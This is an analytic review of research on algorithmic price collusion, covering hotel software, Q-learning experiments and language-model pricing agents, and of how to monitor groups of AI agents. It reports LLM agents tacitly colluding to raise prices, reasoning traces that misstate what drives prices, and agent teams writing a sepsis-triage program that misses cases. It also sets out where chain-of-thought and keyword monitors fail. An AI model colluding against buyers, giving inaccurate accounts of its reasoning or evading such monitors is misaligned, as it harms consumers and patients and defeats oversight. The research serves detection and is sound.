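A log may contain suspicious entries, but most also have an innocent explanation:

| Entry | Innocent explanation | What would help to interpret it |
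|---|---|---|
| Margins rise after the software arrives, although costs are flat | Better forecasting | Margins on products with no close competitor; the dates when rivals automated |
| The agent keeps a high price although a lower one earned more when it last tried it | A lucky day, or slow learning | Profits in the periods after the trial, over many trials |
| A rival answers each cut at once, and prices later climb back | A shared cost change, or a fixed matching rule | Wholesale costs; the rival's response to a price increase |
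| The agent has tried no lower price for months | It has finished experimenting | A new trial price |

A firm that sells many products could make the first comparison from its own records. In the German petrol study, margins rose only at stations with competitors. Weaker competition would be a more likely explanation if a retailer's margins rose only on products that rivals also sell than if they rose on everything. The comparison isn't conclusive, because software that uses rivals' prices has more information where there are rivals. Courthoud's one-seller exploration test uses the trial prices more systematically.

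A log is also more useful if it records the price the software recommended as well as the price the manager charged. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022), in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, use hotel managers' delays in acting on recommendations to estimate how guests respond to price. When a manager is slow to act, the hotel keeps charging the old price after the software has updated its recommendation to reflect new information about demand. The recommendation helps the researchers account for that information and better isolate the effect of the price charged. A manager with such an estimate could calculate whether a lower price would have been more profitable, but would still not know how rivals would react.

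### How managers use recommendations

Managers seem to give individual prices much less attention than this would require. In the 2023 study, Garcia and colleagues examined millions of recommendations at nine hotels, whose managers could accept or ignore them. For a given room type and arrival date, managers changed the price about once a month, while the software changed its recommendation about four times as often. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84 per cent of the time, rising to 95 per cent when the recommendation had changed by more than a tenth of the current price.

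Managers examine large recommended price changes less closely than small ones, although a supervisor looking for mistakes would do the reverse. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to managers' limited time. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while entering a different price means opening other screens and working out what to charge. A large recommended change prompts even busy managers to act, and busy managers tend to copy the recommendation.

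The 84 per cent figure leaves out the occasions when a manager did nothing, so it is not directly comparable with the 90 per cent acceptance rate alleged in the Atlantic City lawsuit. But it shows that acceptance rates can be high because managers lack time, without any understanding between hotels.

The designers of pricing software have a reason to exaggerate the price changes it recommends. They want managers to update prices more often, and managers are more likely to respond to a bigger suggested change. Garcia and colleagues estimate that recommendations overstated the appropriate change by about 20 per cent on average. This estimate depends on their model of how managers decide, but it suggests that a manager can't treat a recommendation as a neutral forecast.

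At the online fashion retailer Zalando, software sets prices by default and people can override it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides accounted for about 7 per cent of daily prices. Category managers, who know the fashion market, propose overrides. Pricing managers approve or reject them in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall level of discounts suits each country's business targets. Neither job involves asking why the software's price is profitable.

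Huelden and colleagues tested the overrides by blocking some at random. In an experiment with 32,000 products, they blocked only overrides that a forecast had rated as poor, and profits rose. In a larger experiment with 650,000 products, blocking all overrides reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit, so the category managers evidently had some information that the software lacked.

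Zalando's overrides could only lower prices or leave them unchanged. A firm that kept only the overrides with the best predicted profit would therefore filter out price cuts. There is no evidence of collusion at Zalando, but in a market where agents had learned to keep prices high, the same filter could remove the cuts most likely to disrupt that pricing.

### Overriding a collusive agent

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* tested what happens when people supervise an agent that is known to collude. Its 300 participants played in pairs, each running a firm that sold the same product and had no costs. Sixty simulated buyers would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper firm. Prices were whole numbers, and economists would consider 3 or 4 above the competitive level.

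The agent had learned its strategy by Q-learning before the experiment and no longer changed it. It charged 4 until someone deviated, then charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4. Participants knew that it was meant to maximise their long-run profit and had practised against it for 15 rounds.

One group of participants set prices themselves, a second could delegate all pricing to a collusive agent for a whole game, and a third could get the agent's advice and override it. Access to the agent made the market more competitive. By the last of five games, average market prices were 3.1 without the agent, 2.7 in the group that could delegate and 2.2 in the group that got advice.

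The overrides explain much of this. Participants advised to charge 4 often charged less, which set off the punishment. When the agent then advised them to charge 1, they charged more 32 to 43 per cent of the time. These overrides prolonged the price war, because the agent would recommend 4 again only after both firms had charged 1 in the same round. The agent's low-price advice should have lasted one round, but it lasted 1.9 rounds on average and as many as 21.

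These participants broke up collusion without trying to detect it. They had one product and a decision to make every round, whereas the hotel managers had many rooms and dates to price and usually copied the software's prices. Real supervisors may therefore disrupt collusive agents much less than the experiment suggests.

### Markets that mix people and software

Other experiments assigned an algorithm to some sellers and left the rest to people. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, used much the same market and agent with 313 participants, who played three games each. A price of 1 was the competitive benchmark and 4 the monopoly price. These are the average market prices over all three games, with simulations supplying the markets that had no people:

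| Sellers | Two-seller market | Three-seller market |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One algorithm, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two algorithms and one person | not applicable | 2.48 |
| Algorithms only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm made no significant difference, but replacing both raised the price almost to the monopoly level. With three sellers, a single algorithm seems to have lowered prices because the two people failed to coordinate with it. People improved with practice, and by their last game three people reached an average of 2.40, about the same as three algorithms.

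Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found the opposite effect of one algorithm among three sellers. Their 309 participants chose between a high price of 100 and a low price of 60. In some markets an algorithm replaced one person. It started high, and then chose the high price with a probability equal to the share of its two rivals that had just done so. Some participants knew whether they faced an algorithm, while others knew only that there was a 50 per cent chance. The table shows how often sellers, including the algorithm, chose the high price in the middle rounds of the last game:

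| | Participants knew | Participants were uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 28% | 22% |
| Two people and an algorithm | 38% | 51% |

The algorithm's effect was statistically significant only where participants were uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Hybrid collusion*, found no significant effect with four sellers. In *Competition Between Human and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Markets*, Schauer and Schnurr (2022) had people and reinforcement-learning algorithms compete in near real time. In their preliminary results, mixed markets colluded less than either all-human or all-algorithm markets.

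The effect of pricing software on prices appears to depend on the algorithm's strategy and the number of sellers, so a monitor can't infer from a high price that software is setting it. In *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), Q-learning agents tended to cooperate less than people did in a repeated two-player game.

### Recognising an algorithm

Normann and Sternberg also asked the uncertain participants to rate their confidence that an algorithm was present from 0 to 100, and paid them up to two euros for a good guess. The average answer was 46 when there was an algorithm and 58 when there was not, which is on the wrong side of 50 in both cases. On average, participants would have earned more by always answering 50.

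The payment rule rewarded extreme answers even from people who leaned only slightly one way, so the averages are unreliable as probabilities, but the direction of the error is still informative. Participants who had seen more failed attempts at coordination were more likely to suspect an algorithm, although the algorithm made coordination more successful. One participant wrote that including the algorithm "could damage the mutual trust between the companies".

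Participants could have used the opening price as a clue. The algorithm opened every game with the high price, while people did so only between a third and a half of the time. But nobody had told them how the algorithm worked, so the participants did not know that a low opening price ruled out the algorithm.

People did much better in the delegation experiment:

| Average stated chance that an algorithm was present | When it was | When it was not |
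|---|---|---|
| Normann and Sternberg | 46% | 58% |
| Delegation experiment, full delegation | 81% | 38% |
| Delegation experiment, advice with overrides | 59% | 46% |

These participants had practised against the agent and could test whether a rival was using it. A participant could undercut a rival charging 4 and see whether it dropped to 1, then charge 1 as well and see whether it went straight back to 4. Some began their games with this test. Rivals that fully delegated pricing to the agent always passed. When rivals could override the agent's advice, their behaviour matched its strategy less closely and participants found them harder to identify.

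The two experiments also differed in the number of sellers, the choice of prices and the payment for guesses, so practice and testing may not explain all of the improvement. The participants also knew exactly which program they were looking for, an advantage few managers have.

Werner's participants knew which sellers were algorithms but had to work out the strategy by playing. Werner compared their prices in the last game with four possible responses. Against one algorithm, an estimated 61 per cent kept charging 4, while 29 per cent exploited it. They undercut it by charging 3, charged 1 when it did, and undercut it again when it returned to 4. This second group had evidently learned when the algorithm would go back to the higher price.

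They had not necessarily learned which strategy earned the most. With one algorithm, the cycle earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105 a round, which is less than the 120 from charging 4. With two algorithms, the cycle averages 100, which is more than the 80 from charging 4. Yet the estimated share of people who used the cycle was 29 per cent in both markets. The estimates come from only 32 and 21 people, but they suggest that someone can learn to predict an agent's next price without understanding why its strategy keeps prices high.

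### No direct test of judging collusion

None of these experiments showed people a price history or pricing log and asked whether the sellers were colluding. Normann and Sternberg came closest, but they asked about the presence of an algorithm, which is a different question because people can collude without one and a market that includes one can be competitive.

We have to infer what a human monitor can detect, mainly from the statistical tests. Those tests set an upper limit, since even an experienced person can't tell colluding sellers from competing ones when their price histories are identical. The tests don't show how close a real manager or official comes to that limit when the records do contain a clue.

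Researchers could measure this with existing simulations, where they know which agents are colluding. They could show some participants only the prices, show others the seller's full log, and let a third group force a price cut and watch the response. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) already provides part of what they would need, a sandbox where participants test their own pricing rules before competing. Participants enter a pair of recent prices, one for each seller, and see what their rule would charge next. A manager with such a tool could discover that the firm's agent punishes price cuts, but would need the rival's agent to find out whether it does the same.

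## Language-model sellers and their written reasoning

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language-model agent writes text before it sets a price, and it often gives a reason for the price. An operator or authority could use this reasoning trace to find out why a price is high. The trace's value as evidence depends on whether the stated reason is the real one and whether a reader would recognise collusion in it.

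### Small changes to the instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the standard market for 300 periods. Each agent saw its unit cost, up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and two short files of plans and insights that it had written the period before. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that its rival was also software. The agents could not exchange messages.

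Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, far fewer than Q-learning agents typically need. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second version, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. They were substantially higher with the first, and the sellers' joint profit was close to the monopoly maximum.

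An operator would be unlikely to see either version as an invitation to collude. The second gave the agents no new information, since agents given the first also answered, 20 times out of 20, that undercutting sells more. Asking the model directly would not have helped either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not.

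They repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the first version. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponds to a collusion index of 0.43.

### What the plans revealed

The GPT-4 agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. Agents given the first version of the instructions, which led to higher prices, wrote about 60 per cent of the 221.

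To find out whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a warning against price wars, erased its insights and let it choose again. Its price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. When they inserted advice to undercut instead, the price was 0.038 lower. Both interventions erased the agent's insights, so the difference between their results must come from the inserted wording. The plans therefore influence prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

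How often agents' plans discuss price wars is a poor guide to the prices they set. A third version of the instructions differed from the second by telling agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which should make retaliation less of a deterrent. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, but the plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

### Comparing stated causes with estimated ones

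Lee and Park asked whether reasoning traces correctly describe what drives an agent's prices. They tested nine models over 300 rounds, with two sellers and then with three. Every seller in a market used the same model. Each agent saw the previous prices and its own cumulative profit, and had to reason step by step before choosing a price. With two sellers, they ran each model three to five times under each of two prompts.

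For the two-seller markets, the comparison worked as follows:

1. Another language model read each trace and listed its causal claims, such as that the rival's price affects the agent's own. A claim counted if it appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.
2. Statistical tests estimated which variables actually influenced one another. The main test, for Granger causality, asks whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another.
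3. The researchers compared the two sets of links for four variables: the agent's price, its rival's price, its sales and its profit.

They combined the results into a score,

$$C = \frac{3J + 2\phi + 1}{6}$$

where $J$ is the number of links found in both sets divided by the number found in either, and $\phi$ is the share of the common links that run in the same direction. Suppose the traces claim three links and the data show three, of which two are the same. Then $J$ is 2/4, and if both common links run in the same direction, the score is 0.75.

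Lee and Park measured intent separately. They used a keyword search to classify each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classified each price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if it was about equal. The intent gap is 0 if the traces and the prices fall into the three categories in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no category in common.

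| Model | Collusion index, as published | Collusion index, corrected | Agreement on causes | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.69 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −1.29 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
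| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | −1.38 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −1.66 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Lee and Park put the competitive and monopoly profits at 0.183 and 0.316, but the market's demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337, so their index needs correcting. On their scale, the true competitive profit scores 0.30 and the true monopoly profit 1.16. The correction doesn't change the order of the models, but only three of the nine earn more than the corrected competitive profit.

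With three sellers, the published benchmarks are about right. The index was 0.36 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Haiku 4.5. Lee and Park report that collusion weakened in all three models when a third seller joined, but after the correction only Sonnet's index clearly fell.

They also report a rank correlation of −0.30 between collusion and agreement on causes (p = 0.43), and conclude that the two are not significantly related. The nine rows above give +0.50 (p = 0.17), which is also not significant but has the opposite sign. Without Sonnet 4.5, the correlation is 0.95, so among the other eight models, those with higher profits gave more accurate accounts of their pricing. An alarm for inaccurate reasoning would mostly have flagged models that were earning poor profits because they undercut each other. Since one model changes the result so much, the direction of any general relationship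 remains uncertain.

The score is also less reliable when prices are steady, because the tests cannot estimate reactions from a price that never moves. With three sellers, Sonnet 4.5 discussed every rival in its traces, but in a representative run the tests found only one of the six possible links between sellers' prices. GPT-5's prices moved more, and the tests found all six links in five of six runs. Sonnet's low score may therefore reflect stable prices more than inaccurate explanations. Some links, such as the effect of an agent's price on its sales, exist in this market whatever the agent intends, so it can score well by stating basic economics in its trace.

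### Accurate reasoning can still describe collusion

Lee and Park's results support the claim that a monitor who checks only whether the reasoning is accurate will not flag an agent that accurately describes its own collusion. Of the nine models, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account, and it still earned more than the competitive profit. This claim is narrower than the paper's subtitle, which begins "Why Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Cannot Detect Collusion" ("chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace).

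But a monitor who reads the traces for signs of cooperation could catch such an agent because its reasoning is accurate. Lee and Park accept that a regulator could identify coordination by the Claude models from their reasoning alone. They did not have a person or another model judge from the traces whether the sellers were colluding, so the experiment gives no detection or false-alarm rate for this kind of monitoring.

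The data contain a hint that a simple word search for cooperative language might work. The traces of the six open-source models contained no such language, and after the correction all six earned less than the competitive profit, so the search would have raised no false alarms about them.

The evidence on intent is inconclusive. Lee and Park report that the Claude models priced cooperatively when they stated cooperative intent, and cite the small intent gap as support. But two sellers that both hold the monopoly price are matching each other, so the price measure classifies them as neutral. A small gap would then mean that most of their text was neutral too. Sonnet 4.5's result also comes from only six runs. In addition, keyword matching cannot distinguish an agent that plans to cooperate from one that considers cooperating and decides against it.

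### Checking written plans against behaviour

Both of these studies used models that their makers have since replaced, and newer models may write out less of their reasoning. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran a newer test that compares what agents write with how they respond to a forced price cut. They copied a running market, including the agents' histories and notes, and cut one agent's price by 10 per cent in the copy. They measured the rival's response as the difference between its next price in the copy and in the original.

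One experiment ran GPT-5.2 in the set-up of Fish and colleagues for eight sessions of 100 periods. After one seller cut its price, a rival that cared only about current profit would have lowered its own price by about 37 per cent of the cut. GPT-5.2 matched the cut in full. 46 per cent of its responses mentioned price wars or retaliation. Its plans had included instructions such as "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", so a monitor who read them would have correctly predicted the reaction.

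The plans were less informative about the price. Only two of the eight sessions settled at prices typical of a cartel. In those two sessions, three of the four agents' final plans included a rule to cut prices if a rival did. Three of the four final plans in the two sessions that settled at low prices also had such a rule.

Tran and Yu also restarted one of the cartel-like sessions with the same prices, history and plans, but told the agents that only the current period's profit counted. The rival lowered its price by only 40 per cent of a cut, although its plan was still to match the cut. This test used just four cuts, but it suggests that a monitor needs to know an agent's current instructions as well as its plan.

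Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, produced false alarms by mentioning price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of responses, though they did not retaliate when tested. A result from one of these models also casts doubt on evidence from Fish and colleagues, who had found that each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price and had read this as a sign of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found a stronger tendency of this kind in an agent told to ignore future profit, which would have no reason to punish a rival.

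OpenAI hides the reasoning of some of its models, so Tran and Yu could analyse only those models' notes. An operator that rents one of these models cannot read its reasoning either.

### Markets that mix models

In most of these experiments all the sellers used the same model, but real competitors may buy from different vendors. Lee tested the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning set to the minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran 20 markets for each of eleven combinations of models. Each market had four sellers and lasted 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

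| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 |
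| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Gemini raised prices the most. It opened at 3.00 in every run, lowered its price for about 30 periods and then largely stopped reacting, so markets that contained it tended to settle at high prices. GPT usually kept prices from settling, with only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers becoming stable, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. The effects of particular two-model mixtures are less certain, since none remains significant after Lee's main correction for testing several at once.

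Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. Lee and Park's experiments suggest that it also depends on the set-up. Haiku 4.5, the Claude model in the table, had an index of only 0.19 in their three-seller market, where it had a different prompt, no notes and no long price history. An authority could not safely approve a model for pricing based on one test.

The agents' notes would have misled a monitor who searched them for keywords. These are the shares of notes containing each term, across all the markets in which a model appeared:

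| Term | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Collude" or "collusion" | 23% | 21% | 34% | 0.1% |
| "Cooperate" or "coordinate" | 53% | 46% | 24% | 0.5% |
| "Price war" | 26% | 4% | 53% | 4% |

DeepSeek agents wrote about collusion most often, and they described their outcomes as tacit collusion even in the half of all-DeepSeek runs that ended near the competitive price. In four runs, Gemini agents kept their prices at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit, and called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. An agent's written admission of collusion can therefore be wrong. GPT agents almost never used such words, yet buyers in the all-GPT markets paid more on average than a cartel would have charged. Those prices drifted and probably weren't collusive, but a monitor concerned with harm to buyers would still want to detect them.

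### Who is responsible for the high price

Gemini did the most to raise prices but did not earn the most from them. When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's lower price won it more buyers, and its profit exceeded Gemini's by 28 per cent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. The gap lasted because Gemini rarely retaliated. After the first 30 periods, it responded to only 22 per cent of new undercuts by cutting its own price. When Fish and colleagues paired agents given their two different versions of the instructions, the agent with the lower price also earned more.

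Lee points out that this complicates liability. An investigator would find that the firm that led prices upwards gained relatively little, and that the firm that profited most only priced slightly below its rivals. Neither firm need have intended its part, because each may have just bought a different model and told it to maximise profit.

The audit for calibrated regret would not have to choose between them. At those average prices, charging about 1.50 would have raised a Gemini seller's profit for the period from 0.17 to 0.25, and a DeepSeek seller's from 0.20 to 0.26. An auditor who knew their costs would find substantial regret in both, whichever had led.

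Operators could also be held responsible for the instructions they give. The CMA already advises firms to tell language models not to collude, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that such an instruction weakened collusion between pricing agents, although it describes checking firms' prompts as impractical at present. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose experiment Lee reviews, had agents choose quantities instead of prices and found that external enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) suggests that regulators may need to examine instructions, reasoning traces and responses to different market histories together. An authority with compulsory powers could demand the instructions and reasoning traces as business records, if the operator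 had kept them, but would have to test the agent to obtain its responses.

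## What the pricing evidence implies for monitoring groups of AI agents

Companies also use groups of language-model agents for work that has nothing to do with prices, such as writing software. A supervisor could apply the pricing evidence to these groups through the following argument:

1. Agents that nobody told to coordinate can produce a joint result that harms someone, even if each agent looks acceptable alone.
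2. The same behaviour can have different causes, so the supervisor has to test how the agents would respond in situations that have not arisen.
3. Recognising coordination also takes a benchmark, meaning an account of what independent agents would have done.
4. All of this requires access to the agents and their records, which the supervisor has to arrange before a problem appears.

Outside pricing, there is good evidence that a group can fail even when its members seem fine. There is much less evidence about how to diagnose such failures, and the case for early access rests largely on analogy.

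*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, the agents want the same thing but choose incompatible ways of getting it. In conflict, their goals partly differ and they miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, they cooperate where people wanted them to compete. High prices are a case of collusion, while most experiments on teams of agents are about something closer to miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems improve, but think better systems could make collusion worse.

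### Acceptable agents in a harmful group

An audit for calibrated regret can expose some colluding sellers by examining each one separately, but it passes a seller whose speed keeps both its own price and its rival's high. Q-learning agents can also look nearly competitive against scripted rivals but charge far more with their usual partners. More generally, Xu and colleagues show that a test that examines one agent at a time can miss coordination that is visible only when the agents are examined together.

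Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

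*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of Claude models that their developer had already trained to behave safely. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to 1,000 dollars or less. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. That would cost at least 1,445 dollars per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

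Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 35 or 36 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and about 5 points or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

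An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from how far the same model's teams fell short on a different task. The gap also did not shrink consistently in more capable models, which weakens the hope that such failures will fade as AI improves. An earlier study, *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found across 12 tasks that groups met business goals better than single agents but followed their behavioural guidelines less closely.

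These teams had one operator and a shared goal, and no agent gained at another's expense, so they were not colluding. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent finishes its own part and none takes charge of the safety of the whole. The gap is good evidence that a team can behave worse than one of its members would alone, but not that such teams learn to keep a harmful arrangement going, as some pricing agents seem to.

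### Agents built on the same model

Q-learning agents need many periods to arrive at a joint pattern of prices. Agents that run on the same language model may act alike from the start, without reacting to each other at all. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with agents that forecast the answers to 50 questions. The errors of two agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. When every pair among $N$ forecasters has the same correlation $\rho$, the group is worth

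$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. For ten agents with a correlation of 0.68, that is about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

Models from different companies can also resemble each other. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, perhaps because the companies train their models on overlapping data and in similar ways. The resemblance was much weaker when Xu and colleagues had language models bid in a simulated auction. After they controlled for everything an auditor could observe about each order, the bids of two agents on the same model correlated at 0.053, and those of agents on different models hardly correlated at all. Xu and colleagues suggest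 that forecasts are more alike because all competent models approach the same true answer, whereas a bid has no true answer.

Similar behaviour can do harm even if nobody intends it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's finding that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that uses it, yet leave society worse off than if the organisations had judged independently. If many employers screen job applicants with the same model, a situation that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates, they might all reject the same people, and no employer could discover this from its own records.

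A monitor who sees several agents doing the same thing can't conclude that they are responding to each other. The monitor can test for this by changing what one agent does and watching the rest. A pricing agent that deters price cuts will react, while agents that merely share a model have no reason to.

Agreement among copies of a model is also weak evidence that they are right. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents in teams review each other's work, in some versions with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, but this did not reliably close the gap with single agents. That may be partly because the reviewers ran on the same model as the coders, though the experiment didn't test this.

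### The same result for different reasons

An unsafe program written by a team of agents can be as hard to explain as a price of 1.70. Perhaps no agent tested the finished program, or one noticed the danger and didn't fix it, or all of them put cost ahead of safety. To find out, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it.

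Across the five models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference was only 4 points. They then tried several changes to the teams:

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One coder becomes safety lead and may change any file | 26 points | 76% |
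| The project manager writes a safety document for everyone | 15 points | 6% |
| Both | 32 points | 62% |

The safety document evidently worked in some other way, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the agents more cautious. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Two teams with equally poor results may therefore need different remedies, just as colluding and badly trained pricing agents do.

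Groups with equally good results can also differ. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses or exchange messages, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings above and below the target, so they have to settle into different roles.

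One set of groups received only the rules. In a second set, each agent also had an invented personality, and in a third, the agents had personalities and were told to think about what the others might do. The three sets had similar success rates. But the current guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in the third set, which Riedl interprets as a sign that the group had become a stable unit. An observer who looked only at success rates would have missed this difference. A small change in wording altered how the agents behaved as a group, as it did with the pricing agents of Fish and colleagues.

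Testing responses is harder with language than with prices. An auditor can draw a strategy graph for two sellers because there are only 225 states to query. The state of a team of language-model agents includes every message so far, and a single 20-word message from a 1,000-word vocabulary could take $10^{60}$ forms, so a supervisor can test only a few of the possible changes.

Tran and Yu's method of copying a running market and changing one price could be adapted to a team. An operator could save a team's state halfway through its work, insert a report that the program was missing sepsis cases and see whether any agent acted on it. Because language models don't always respond in the same way, the operator would need to run several copies with the report and several without. Srinivasan and colleagues varied the team's setup but not what happened midway, so the case for using such tests on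 teams is still an analogy from pricing. Pricing researchers have run forced price cuts for years and still disagree about what the responses mean.

### What independent agents would have done

Few settings outside pricing offer a benchmark as clear as the competitive price, and conclusions can depend heavily on which one a researcher chooses. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show this for the question of whether language models agree with each other too much. A common benchmark considers only how accurate the models are. If two independent models answer correctly with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, they will both be right or both be wrong with probability

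$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of questions. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while on the hard half each is right 60 per cent of the time, again independently. Each model is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but they now match on all of the easy questions and 52 per cent of the hard ones, or 76 per cent in total. The extra 8 points come entirely from the variation in difficulty between questions, although they could be mistaken for a tendency the models share.

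When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the benchmark, much of the excess agreement that earlier studies had found among language models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, they appeared unrelated, and signs of a connection emerged only as the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough benchmark can explain away any pattern of agreement. Question difficulty plays the same role here as uncertain cost does in pricing.

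The high correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* have a similar weakness, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who each give a coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads will always miss by the same amount in the same direction, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither has copied the other or made a mistake. Some of the correlation between language models must come from events that no forecaster could have predicted.

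A researcher with no theory of independent behaviour can build a benchmark by shuffling the data. Riedl calculated, for each group in the guessing game,

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is the difference between agent $k$'s guess and an equal share of the target. $I(A;B)$, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A positive $S$ means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate guesses do when added up. Riedl then compared the result with the same calculation on shuffled versions of the data.

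Only about 3.5 per cent of the 600 groups passed the usual 5 per cent test for significance, fewer than one would expect by chance, yet the pooled data gave overwhelming evidence of coordination. This is a problem for a supervisor, who usually has only one group to judge. The same difficulty arose in the German petrol study, where the average effect was clear but did not identify any particular market.

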